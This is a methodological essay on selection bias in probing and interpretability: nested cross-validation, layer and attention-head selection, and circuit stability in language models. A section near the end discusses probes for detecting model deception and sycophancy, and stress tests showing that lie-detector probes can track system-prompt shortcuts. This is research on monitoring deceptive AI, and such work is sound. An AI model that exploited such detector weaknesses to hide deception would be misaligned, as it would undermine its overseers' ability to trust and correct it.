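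Cawley and Talbot concluded in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) that the effects of overfitting during selection are often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. A comparison can therefore favour a method because researchers tuned its settings more. They also argued that when choosing settings, it is at least as important for a score to have low variance as to be unbiased.

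The remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats every choice inside each training fold, so that the outer fold serves only for reporting. Krstajic and colleagues trace it to the statistician Stone, who in 1974 distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. For a probe with 32 candidate layers it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds, keeping related items together.
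2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining data into three inner folds.
3. At each layer, train a probe on two inner folds and score it on the third. Do this three times, so that each inner fold is scored once, and average the results.
4. Take the layer with the highest average, train a probe there on all the data outside the outer fold, and score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds and report the average of the five outer scores.
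6. To obtain a probe for actual use, run the same search on the whole dataset and train at the layer it picks.

Steps 2 and 3 require 5 × 3 × 32 = 480 inner fits. Step 4 adds five more fits, and step 6 adds 97. These fits take little compute for linear probes, because the language model processes each example once and the researcher can train every probe on the saved activations from all 32 layers. Steering takes far more compute, because each configuration changes the model's output and so requires new answers. Every question is in the training data of four outer folds, so a search over 32 configurations needs 128 steered answers per question, or about 105,000 for TruthfulQA, before any outer scoring.

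On Varma and Simon's pure-noise data, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, which is much closer to the true 50% than 37.8% is, but slightly too pessimistic. They attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but this cannot fully explain it, because more training data doesn't help when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that they held out one sample at a time from two classes of 20. Removing a sample leaves its class in the minority, which can bias the classifier towards the other class. Larger outer folds with balanced classes would avoid this. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* also used noise data, and found that nested cross-validation and a simple train/test split both stayed at chance level for every sample size. Only methods that pooled training and test data gave optimistic results.

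### What a nested score refers to

Because the five outer folds may select five different layers, their average score estimates the performance of the whole procedure rather than that of any particular layer. The procedure here is to search 32 layers with three inner folds and keep the best, using four-fifths of the data. The same is true of simpler forms of cross-validation. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, the error rate describes the algorithm for building a model rather than a specific model. Krstajic and colleagues call the result a "P-estimate", where P stands for the protocol, to emphasise that changing the grid of settings or the number of folds changes what is estimated.

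Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, also treat tuning as a legitimate part of a learning procedure, as long as it uses only training data. If noisy inner scores lead the search to a poor layer, the outer score will be lower, as it should be, because anyone who followed the procedure would run the same risk. The outer estimate therefore includes selection regret but not selection inflation.

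If nested cross-validation gives 74% and the final search over the whole dataset picks layer 17, the researcher can say that probes chosen this way are about 74% accurate on similar data. The result does not establish that the layer 17 probe is 74% accurate, let alone that the model represents the property at that layer. The layer picked in each outer fold is worth reporting, because if all five folds also picked layer 17, that would be some evidence that the choice is stable. A developer deploying one specific probe needs a separate test set for it. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of a single trained classifier.

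The estimate also depends on how the items happened to fall into folds. Krstajic and colleagues repeated nested cross-validation 50 times with different divisions and reported the lowest and highest errors along with the mean. For the 32-layer search that would mean 24,000 inner fits. Eve and colleagues give the variance of an average over K random splits as

variance = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between scores from two splits of the same data. More splits shrink the first term, but the second approaches τ, because no number of splits creates new items. The benefit can still be considerable. On real data, 20 splits were worth up to about 11 times as much test data as a single split. In simulations with 200 splits the factor was about 5 for ridge regression, a linear method, and 15 for a more flexible one, so linear probes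 may be near the lower end.

Scores from different splits are correlated, so a standard error calculated as if each split were an independent experiment will be too small. It shrinks toward zero as splits are added, even though the real uncertainty does not.

### The split in Inference-Time Intervention

Inference-Time Intervention combined two of these approaches. Li and colleagues chose heads and directions on one half of TruthfulQA, scored the model on the other half, and then swapped the halves, which is sound for those two choices. They set the number of heads, K, and the steering strength, α, in a sweep on about 81 questions from the same benchmark (5% of it for fitting and 5% for validation).

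The slice very probably overlaps the test data. Li and colleagues do not mention leaving the 81 questions out of the main evaluation, and the two folds appear to cover all 817. If they do, every question in the slice was also a test question. The instructions for the public code, *honest_llama*, run the evaluation script with fixed values of 48 heads, a strength of 15 and two folds. This confirms that Li and colleagues set K and α outside the two-fold evaluation, but it does not show which questions they used to do so.

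A rough calculation suggests that the overlap matters little for the headline result, a 32.6-point rise for Alpaca. Suppose the sweep compared 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, and steering changed correctness on 40% of questions. On 41 validation questions, the standard error would be 8.4 points, and the best configuration would look about 17 points better than it was. Those questions make up only 5% of the benchmark, so even if the full 17-point overestimate on them carried over to the main evaluation, it would raise the reported gain by only 0.9 points.

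The overlap could be larger, because Li and colleagues averaged the sweep over five random seeds and do not state whether each seed drew a new slice. Five separate draws would have used about 185 different questions for validation, or 23% of the benchmark. The sweep would then have been less noisy, and on the same assumptions the effect would still be under two points. This uncertainty would matter for a method that gained only three points. Leaving the 81 questions out of the test set would easily avoid it. That would keep 736 questions for testing and, if steering changed 20% of answers, raise the standard error only from 1.56 to 1.65 points.

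Li and colleagues' description suggests that they split the probe data at random into training and validation sets, four to one, by question-and-answer pair rather than by question. With about seven pairs per question, nearly every validation pair would then have shared its question with at least one training pair. This overlap could distort the best head's 83.3% accuracy in either direction, and perhaps the ranking of the heads. It would not leak into the steering scores, because those tests used questions from the other half of the benchmark.

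### Fresh items, new datasets and new tasks

All the splits so far divide a single dataset, so a test on fresh items from it supports claims only about that dataset. Broader claims require different held-out data.

| Held-out data | What changes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items from the same dataset | The questions | The chosen configuration works on questions of this kind from this source |
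| A new dataset for the same task | The source, topics and wording as well | The result does not depend on quirks of one dataset |
| A new task | What the model has to do as well | The probe or vector captures something more general, such as truthfulness |

Liu and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a held-out split of one dataset may not carry over to other datasets. They trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA, tuned it on a validation split and tested it on a separate split, where it was 82.3% accurate. On eight other datasets, covering sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries, its average accuracy was 54.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave similar accuracy in both settings, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 63.3% on the other datasets.

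The 82.3% came from data that was not used for fitting or choosing, so the fall of 28 points is not selection inflation. The probe does work on TruthfulQA questions, but it seems to rely on features specific to that benchmark, possibly including surface cues like those that Namjoo and colleagues found. A more careful split of TruthfulQA would not have exposed this reliance.

Liu and colleagues then trained on 41 datasets from tasks other than the test tasks. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chose the heads that did best on each training dataset's validation split, and trained a final probe on the selected heads together. They tuned the remaining settings on the training tasks alone. Accuracy on the unseen tasks reached about 70%. They also ran easier versions, in which the training data included other datasets from the same task as the test dataset, or a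 training split of the test dataset itself.

The precision of an estimate of how well a method works on new datasets depends on the number of datasets tested as well as the number of questions. If a probe's accuracy varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, its average over eight datasets has a standard error of about 3.5 points, even with unlimited questions in each. Inference-Time Intervention improved results on three benchmarks without further tuning, which is useful evidence, but three datasets are too few to show how often the method would fail on others.

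The selection set should also resemble the data that the claim is about. Yen applied the NQ-Swap probes to a different task, in which the model split a biography containing an altered date into separate claims and either copied the wrong year or restored the right one. The layer 20 probe, which had 88% accuracy on NQ-Swap, distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of only 0.63. The layer 28 probe, which had 82% accuracy on NQ-Swap, reached 0.98. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because arbitrary directions at the same layer scored as high as 0.91. Anyone who now chose layer 28 because of its performance on the biographies would be using them as a selection set, and would need another dataset to measure how well the probe works.

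## Choosing the layer a probe reads

Researchers often train one probe at each layer, plot the scores against depth, and quote the peak. If the plotted scores come from the test set, the peak is a test-selected score, meaning the highest test score over all configurations, which can only be identified by looking at the test scores. Researchers should instead use the three-way split described earlier, choosing the layer on the selection set and reporting that layer's test score. They should also decide beforehand how to break ties, for example by taking the earliest layer, and publish the test scores of every layer, with the chosen one marked.

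The full curve of probe scores across layers helps readers judge the chosen layer. Neighbouring layers usually score alike, so a peak whose neighbours also score well is more credible than a spike at a single layer.

### A direct comparison in models of brain recordings

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* measured how much the reported peak score falls when researchers choose the layer without using the test data. The study used models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), electrical recordings from the scalp, rather than language models. These models take in five-second windows of signal, but they also process their input in a series of internal stages, which researchers probe in the same way.

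The study covered five public models and one that its authors had built. Each appeared in two versions, one trained and one with the same architecture but random weights. There were three datasets. APAVA separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, while BCI IV 2a and Lee2019 record people imagining movements. Six models in two versions on three datasets make 36 cells. In each cell the researchers trained a linear probe at every stage, found the stage ŝ with the best validation score, and calculated

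drop = (highest test score at any stage) − (test score at stage ŝ)

The drop averaged 0.034, with a median of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.191. In 10 cells it was zero because the stage that scored highest on validation also scored highest on the test set. The average combines accuracies on BCI IV 2a with AUROCs on the other two datasets.

The researchers also checked the common claim that an intermediate layer represents some property better than the model's final layer does. The claim was an artefact in nine cells, where the best stage on the test set beat the final stage but the stage chosen on validation scored more than 0.01 below the final stage. The advantage remained in 11 cells, and in the other 16 the chosen stage was within 0.01 of the final one.

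The largest remaining advantage was 0.202, for the authors' own model on Lee2019. An untrained copy of that model had an advantage of 0.183, so nearly all of it comes from the architecture rather than training. The authors had also used Lee2019 while developing the model. Averaged over the published values for the five public models, the best stage appears to beat the final one by 0.034 when chosen on the test set, but trails it by 0.003 when chosen on validation data.

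Most of the total drop comes from the smallest dataset.

| Dataset | Validation windows | Test windows | People in the test set | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAVA | 157 | 159 | 4, all new | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| BCI IV 2a | 1,152 | 1,152 | 2, both new | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Lee2019 | 520 | 2,600 | Same as in training | 0.011 | 0.041 |

APAVA accounts for about three quarters of the total. Without it, the average drop is 0.013.

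Such a drop combines inflation and regret, and in one APAVA cell most of it seems to be regret. For the trained version of a model called LuMamba, the best test score at any stage was 0.981, and the stage chosen on validation scored 0.836, a drop of 0.145. The final stage scored 0.975, only 0.006 below the best, and this score has no selection inflation because nobody selected that stage by its score. The researchers chose a poor stage using a validation set of only 157 windows.

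A small selection set can also make the choice unstable. For another model, LUNA, the measured benefit of training on APAVA was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because several stages had nearly equal validation scores and the two runs picked different ones.

### Smaller differences in language models

Three studies of language models reported little inflation, though their checks differ in how directly they test the choice of layer.

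Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to separate factual from hallucinated answers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets. When they repeated the analysis with nested cross-validation, no estimate changed by more than 0.010 AUROC. This comparison may not measure selection inflation, because by their description the standard version of their method already chose layers inside the training folds. If so, both versions kept test data out of layer selection, and their results would agree closely however much choosing layers on test data inflates scores.

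Another of their comparisons is more informative. Choosing the single best layer after seeing the held-out scores gave an average AUROC of 0.952. Their own method, LayerMix, reached 0.954 without using those scores. It ranks layers by cross-validation within the training data and averages the predictions of the top five probes. Averaging itself improves accuracy slightly, so this result doesn't rule out inflation in the 0.952. But if the inflation were large, the score would have been hard to match without using the held-out scores.

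LayerMix leads the best single layer by 0.002 and a probe at the middle layer by 0.013, so an uncertainty of 0.010 would matter when comparing these methods, though not when checking whether the probe works.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied probes for correct answers in 11 models and reported a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large. They describe the check as covering the choice of layer, but their detailed account mentions only the number of dimensions in the probe's input. They compressed the activations to a few dimensions before classifying, used nested cross-validation to choose the number from ten options, and compared the result with a probe that always used eight.

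A probe fixed at eight dimensions has no inflation from choosing that number, unless someone chose it after looking at the same data. A search could improve on eight, since GPT-2 Large did best with three dimensions in a separate sweep, and this would explain the −0.026. The scores also had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 across folds, which is larger than either difference. We can learn little from either difference about how much choosing a layer inflates a score.

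The third study, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested the chosen layer on a separate split. It used a partial correlation to measure how well a linear probe predicts a model's error on each token, controlling for the model's own confidence. The study shortlisted about four layers using one random seed, then chose the layer with the best average score over seven new seeds. On the test split, the chosen layer's score differed from its validation score by an average of 4.3% across 12 models. The test score was lower in nine models and higher by at most 0.006 in the other three.

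These percentages are relative. The largest, 14.1%, was a fall from 0.275 to 0.236 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, or 0.039 in absolute terms. The top three layers differed by less than 0.015, so layer choice is unlikely to explain most of the fall. The paper attributes it to having only three seeds on the test split instead of seven.

Averaging over seeds removes luck in training, because a seed changes a probe's random starting point. It does not correct for choosing a layer that happens to suit the particular text used for scoring, which is why the separate test split was necessary. In the EEG study, training a probe on a fixed split gave exactly the same result for every seed, so the error bar across seeds would have been zero.

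### Why the results differ

The likely causes are the amount of data, the number of layers compared, and the shape of the curve. To estimate the effect of the first two, a researcher needs the standard error of an AUROC. For an AUROC of A measured on n₁ positive and n₂ negative cases, a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

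The table gives the expected inflation for one dataset from the EEG study and two from Lee and colleagues. This is the standard error, assuming equally sized classes and independent items, multiplied by the expected maximum from earlier. The calculation also assumes that all layers are equally good and have independent errors.

| Data | Options | Items | Standard error | Expected inflation | Reported difference |
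|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, APAVA (AUROC 0.85) | 12 stages | 159 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.075 on average |
| Lee and colleagues, TruthfulQA (0.94) | 32 layers | 4,135 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.010 at most |
| Lee and colleagues, HaluEval (0.96) | 32 layers | 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 at most |

The number of options cannot explain the disagreement. The EEG study's own model has 12 stages and the language models have around 30 layers, so the language models should have shown more inflation. Going from 12 options to 32 also raises the expected maximum by only about a quarter. Sample size matters far more here, since the standard error on APAVA is about eight times that on TruthfulQA. Results within the EEG study fit this explanation too, because the same models had much smaller drops on the two larger datasets.

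APAVA's average drop is larger than the calculation predicts. One probable reason is that windows from the same person resemble one another, so 159 windows from four people contain much less information than 159 independent ones. The choice of people may also matter, because the validation and test sets for APAVA and BCI IV 2a came from different people, and a stage that suits one group may not suit another. On Lee2019, the same people appeared in training and testing, and the drop was smallest. Lee2019 also has the largest test set, however, so sample size may also explain the small drop. Lee and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their training and held-out examples were alike.

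The shape of the curve mainly affects regret. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found that five adjacent layers, 17 to 21, all scored above 0.93, against 0.943 for the best, so picking the wrong one of these loses less than 0.013. In the LuMamba cell, two stages differed by about 0.14, so picking the worse one meant a large loss. A flat curve limits inflation only if the measured scores are flat. When layers are equally good but the data are few, the measured curve will be jagged and its peak will be too high.

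Another difference is that the EEG figure includes regret, while the gap between validation and test scores in the third language-model study does not. The EEG method could therefore have given a larger number even with identical data.

All of Lee and colleagues' datasets had more than 4,000 examples, but many probing studies have a few hundred. In the earlier example, with 200 questions and 32 equally good layers, the inflation was 6.7 points. Inflation in a language-model study of that size should be closer to APAVA's than to Lee and colleagues'.

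When data are scarce, a researcher may do better to fix the layer in advance, which requires no selection set and does not inflate the reported score. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the middle layer had an average AUROC of 0.941, only 0.011 below the best layer, and the last layer had 0.918. For the five public EEG models, always using the final stage would have done as well on average as choosing a stage on validation data. When there is enough data to rank the layers but several score similarly, a researcher can average the top few instead of picking one. LayerMix's results differed by at most 0.002 between averaging three, five and seven layers.

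A flat curve of probe scores across layers undermines claims about where a model represents something. Lee and colleagues place the peak for TruthfulQA at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and Cho and colleagues place it at layer 16. The two groups used different examples and probes, and apparently different versions of the model. If the layers around the peak score almost the same, both results can be right about how readable the property is, but neither identifies a special layer. The peak for evaluation-awareness probes also changes with the prompts.

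### Choosing the layer on training data

Some recent work on safety probes chooses the layer by cross-validation on the training data and reserves every evaluation dataset for reporting results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) does this for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio trained a difference-of-means probe at all 32 layers, keeping both members of each contrasting pair in the same fold, and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They report that McKenzie and colleagues (2025) also used training data to choose layer 31 of 80 for high-stakes probes on a larger model.

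Choosing the layer by its training score prevents the choice from inflating the evaluation scores. Whether this method picks a good layer depends on how well the training scores distinguish between layers. For deception, they barely distinguished them, since every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996. Layers 12 and 13 tied at exactly 1.000, and the tie-breaking rule selected layer 12.

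Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours are easiest to detect at later layers, since the method chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. The evidence for this ordering is weak, because deception probes were also nearly perfect at layers 19 and 20, scoring within 0.004 of their result at layer 12.

Near-perfect training scores can also come from a shortcut. Each pair of deception examples used the same true fact, cut off before the end, with a system prompt telling the model to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probed text was identical, so the only difference the probe could detect came from the instruction. The layer with the best score may be the one that best retains the instruction, which is not necessarily the best layer for detecting lies.

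von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed that this is a real danger. They tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, several of them trained on data in which the system prompt gave away the label. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply broke the formatting rule and the wrong reply followed it, so a probe that tracks obedience would get the answers backwards. Other tests set truth against what the model considered likely, or against the beliefs of a character it was playing. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Cross-validation cannot reveal such a failure, because the shortcut works equally well in every fold.

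Bajwa and Poesio evaluated the deception probes mainly on data that differed from the training data, where the probes did much worse. On role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, the best of five probes had an AUROC of 0.706. On another set, where the label again depended only on the system prompt, four of the five scored above 0.95. Their results do not show whether another layer would have done better on role-playing. The layer with the highest training score can be a poor choice for other data, as it was when Yen switched to biographies.

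A researcher with several evaluation datasets can choose the layer on one and report scores only on the others. Holding out each dataset in turn and choosing the layer on the rest uses the data more efficiently. This is nested cross-validation with whole datasets as the folds.

### Choosing among kinds of probe

The same precautions apply to choosing the kind of probe. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer without using the evaluation data, but they compared five kinds of probe on the evaluation sets and discussed which was best on each. One of those sets has only 54 examples, so an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.03. The differences among the four probes that scored above 0.95 are therefore mostly uninformative. The paper reports results for all five, so readers can judge this for themselves.

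Settings within a probe can matter more than the layer. Lee and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small, and found in a sweep that a strong penalty worked best. On instruction-tuned models, replacing a common default with the stronger penalty raised the best layer's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, and raised that of a competing probe in earlier work from 0.889 to 0.921. These gains are larger than any inflation they found from layer choice, and much larger than LayerMix's lead over the best single layer. If they had tuned only their own probe, they would have understated the competitor's AUROC by 0.032.

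In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used validation scores to make a fairer test of whether probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features improve on ordinary probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each of more than 100 classification datasets, the team picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this first with only standard methods to choose from, then with sparse-autoencoder probes added.

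The new probes beat the standard ones on some datasets, but adding them to the toolkit did not consistently improve results. This was true even in difficult conditions where the researchers had expected them to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and incorrect labels.

This conclusion depends on the researchers having chosen methods by validation score. If they had instead taken the highest test score on each dataset, adding another method could never have lowered the result, and even a useless one would sometimes have raised it by luck. When validation scores decide, a useless method that wins by luck doesn't improve the test score and may lower it. An improvement therefore means that the new method adds something the old ones lacked, and that the validation data were good enough to show when to use it.

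## Choosing attention heads, features and circuits

Researchers choosing a layer compare a few dozen candidates, but those choosing attention heads compare hundreds or thousands and usually keep several. Inference-Time Intervention picks 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads, a choice with about 10⁸³ possible combinations. Comparing the chosen layer with its neighbours is a useful check, but the same check doesn't work for heads because heads within a layer have no meaningful order.

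Nobody can test every possible set of heads, so researchers usually score each head separately and keep the top few. Even this shortcut can produce a convincing false result. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads matters for a task, and that the errors in their measured effects are independent. The five highest scores will average about 2.2 times a single head's standard error. The average of five heads picked in advance would have a standard error only 0.45 times as large as a single head's, so a researcher who ignored the selection would calculate that the top five's average was nearly five standard errors above zero. For the top 48 of 1,024 heads, the figure is over 14, because averaging over more heads reduces the noise but barely reduces the inflation from selection.

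### Discovery and confirmation

The three-way split described earlier works for heads too, with an extra comparison at the end:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, keeping related prompts together.
2. Screen every head on the first set and discard those that show little effect.
3. Rank the remaining heads on the second set and keep the top few. Heads that passed the screen by luck tend to drop down the ranking here.
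4. Freeze the list of heads, the intervention and the outcome measure.
5. Measure the effect of the frozen heads on the third set.
6. Draw many random sets with the same number of heads from each layer, apply the same intervention to them on the third set, and compare.

Step 5 removes selection inflation. Step 6 deals with a different problem, which is that disabling almost any head may do some damage. Matching by layer matters because heads in some layers affect nearly everything the model does. The comparison has to use the third set, since on the earlier sets the chosen heads benefit from luck and the random ones do not. (Significance tests that repeat the whole selection offer another way to deal with this.)

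In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied a shorter version, with one discovery set instead of two, to GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples and split them in half before measuring any head. On the discovery half, Huang set each head's output to zero in turn, recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, and kept the five heads with the largest falls.

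On the held-out half, removing one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), which cuts the word's probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. Huang drew 1,000 sets of each kind, and none had an average drop as large as that of the chosen five.

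There was little selection inflation in this case. Across all 144 heads, the rank correlation between effects on the two halves was 0.974. The fraction of a winner's lead that is real in Hu and Tang's formula equals the expected correlation between two halves of equal size. If 0.974 is a fair estimate of that fraction, less than 3% of the lead was luck, even with 144 candidates and only 100 examples. This is partly because every example in the task has the same form and the heads differ greatly in importance. A more varied task could give a much less stable ranking, and Huang tested only one split.

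The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is weaker. Huang also measured their effect on addition problems. GPT-2 small never answers these correctly, but the log-probability of the right answer can still fall. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on addition by 0.139 nats, so about two thirds of the 0.412 also appeared on addition. A difference at least this large appeared in 7.8% of random sets. In a rerun with 500 examples, which Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets matched it. The five heads clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for many other tasks. Four of them are in the first two layers, where general-purpose processing would be unsurprising. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did pass the specificity test.

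Huang also found a mistake in some existing code for removing a head. The code zeroed part of the attention block's output after the block had already mixed all the heads together. The resulting effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. Testing on held-out data may not reveal this kind of mistake, because a faulty intervention can give the same wrong ranking on every split.

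### Longer selections in practice

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) used four frozen steps to find heads that help Qwen2.5-7B copy a value from earlier in its prompt. Recording attention patterns takes little compute, so the first step ranked all 784 heads by how much they attended to the right value. The second step used separate prompts to test only the top 32, replacing each head's output with its average, one head at a time. The third kept eight heads, at most two per layer, ranking them by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate itself. This rule penalises heads whose high scores rest on noisy measurements.

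The last step used 256 new prompts. Replacing the eight heads reduced the model's preference for the right value by 3.454 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), while replacing control heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.170. Erramilli chose controls that showed little of the copying behaviour, which makes the comparison easier than one with random heads, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. The result applies only to prompts on which the model already clearly preferred the right value over two alternatives.

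Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a trained model continues with "Mary", but early in training the models prefer "John". To find the heads responsible for this early preference, they screened every head on one set of prompts and kept a head only if replacing it improved two measures of the right answer. They ranked the remaining heads on a second set, froze the list, and measured the effect on prompts with new names and new sentence templates.

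In the official 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed the screen. The frozen set also has 21 heads, so the ranking seems to have removed none, leaving the screen as the only filter. The screen tested only the direction of each change, so a head with no effect would pass between a quarter and half of the time, depending on how closely the two measures agree. Useless heads in the frozen set cannot inflate the final result, since the final prompts are new, but they make it harder to tell which heads are responsible.

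Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets of heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. The control sets resembled the chosen heads in six respects, including how much they attended to each name and how strongly they promoted the repeated name. In the official model, replacing the chosen heads shifted the preference towards the right name by 1.092 logits, while no control set exceeded 0.056. In a separately trained copy, the shift was 0.319 for the chosen heads and 0.316 for the best control set, and on a stricter measure at least one control set beat the chosen heads. Random heads would have been a weaker test and might have hidden how close the result in the copy was.

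Dahiya and Blondin also looked for the head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the fully trained model. They picked the head whose replacement did the most harm and called that effect "selection-conditioned", meaning that its size partly reflects how they chose the head. Their evidence for the head's role comes from other experiments, including one in which copying its trained weights into the early 160-million-parameter model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name.

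A head confirmed on fresh prompts for one task may not play the same role in another. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) found a head in Qwen3.6-27B that had as much effect as its entire attention block on a task about identifying languages. Mazaheri then chose the same head in advance for a second task, tracking objects as they change places. The head again had a reliable effect, but only about a fifth as large as that of the full residual stream at that layer, and no head dominated.

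### When every head looks perfect

Selection can also fail when the scores don't distinguish the candidates. For *RealControlBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied Inference-Time Intervention to Qwen3-8B to make it follow formatting rules, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,152 attention heads to distinguish questions with the instruction from the same questions without it, and ranked the heads by probe accuracy on 40 validation examples.

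The median probe accuracy was 100% for all five rules. Depending on the rule, between 643 and 745 heads had perfect scores, but the method used only 48, so tie-breaking determined which heads were selected. LLaMA-7B's truthfulness probes, by contrast, varied enough in accuracy to separate good heads from bad ones.

Part of the problem is that the validation set has only 40 examples. A head with a true accuracy of 98% gets all of them right about 45% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence that one head is better than another. More examples would separate these heads but might not identify the useful ones, because any head that registers the presence of the instruction can solve the task, whether or not it helps the model follow it. Scoring probes by log-probability instead of accuracy would break the ties, but it could favour the heads where the instruction is easiest to detect.

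Steering with the selected heads had no overall effect. Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 3.2% of answers with or without it, compared with 38% to 39% for four methods that steer the residual stream and 95.6% when the prompt contained the instruction. For each steering method and rule, Cai and colleagues chose the configuration that scored best on the same 200 questions they used for the reported results. Choosing on the test questions inflates the steering scores, so it cannot explain why steering with the heads failed.

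Arbitrary head selection may not be the whole explanation either, since nobody has shown that a different 48 heads would have worked. Cai and colleagues suggest probing with harder examples that lack the obvious cue, and using held-out data to choose heads by the effect of intervening on them. Testing every head that way takes a lot of compute, so it helps to narrow the set first with a lighter screen like Erramilli's. A researcher can easily check for saturation beforehand by counting the heads that tie at the cut-off.

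### Circuits

A circuit is a set of model components, often with the connections between them, that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Programs that search for circuits estimate how much each component or connection contributes to the behaviour, average these estimates over a dataset, and keep the components or connections with the highest averages. The resulting diagram has no error bars, although a different sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit.

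Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of prompts (random samples with replacement) from each dataset and ran the search on each sample. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

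New datasets from the same kind of source gave an average of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. But the comparison is hard to interpret, because a fresh sample should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The averages may also cover different tasks, since one of the three tasks had no paraphrases.

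The settings of the search can matter even more. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to produce a later year than the one in the prompt. Two circuits found for this task, using different settings for averaging estimates and altering connections, had a Jaccard index of only 0.086. Yet their predictions differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts. There is therefore no good reason to choose one circuit over the other as the location of the behaviour, just as there is no good reason to single out one layer when several have similar probe scores.

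Instability matters less in circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour poorly, because they were never good evidence about the mechanism. On another task, for example, every circuit for the same model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8.

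Their results are compatible with Huang's stable ranking of heads. Huang removed each head and measured the effect directly, while most of these circuits were found with faster approximations that add noise. Circuits also depend on a cut-off, so small changes in score can change which components near it are included, even when the overall ranking is stable.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit is specific to its task. Across six tasks and five models, they extracted circuits from 1,000 examples per task and measured effects on 200 others. For each example, they listed the 10% of components that seemed most important, then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and two levels of detail.

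| Components | Search method | Median share of an example's list that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

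Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from one example to the next, and on most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, because the circuits shared many components. Comparing only with random components would have missed this, so another task's circuit is a more informative control for claims about a particular task. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples.

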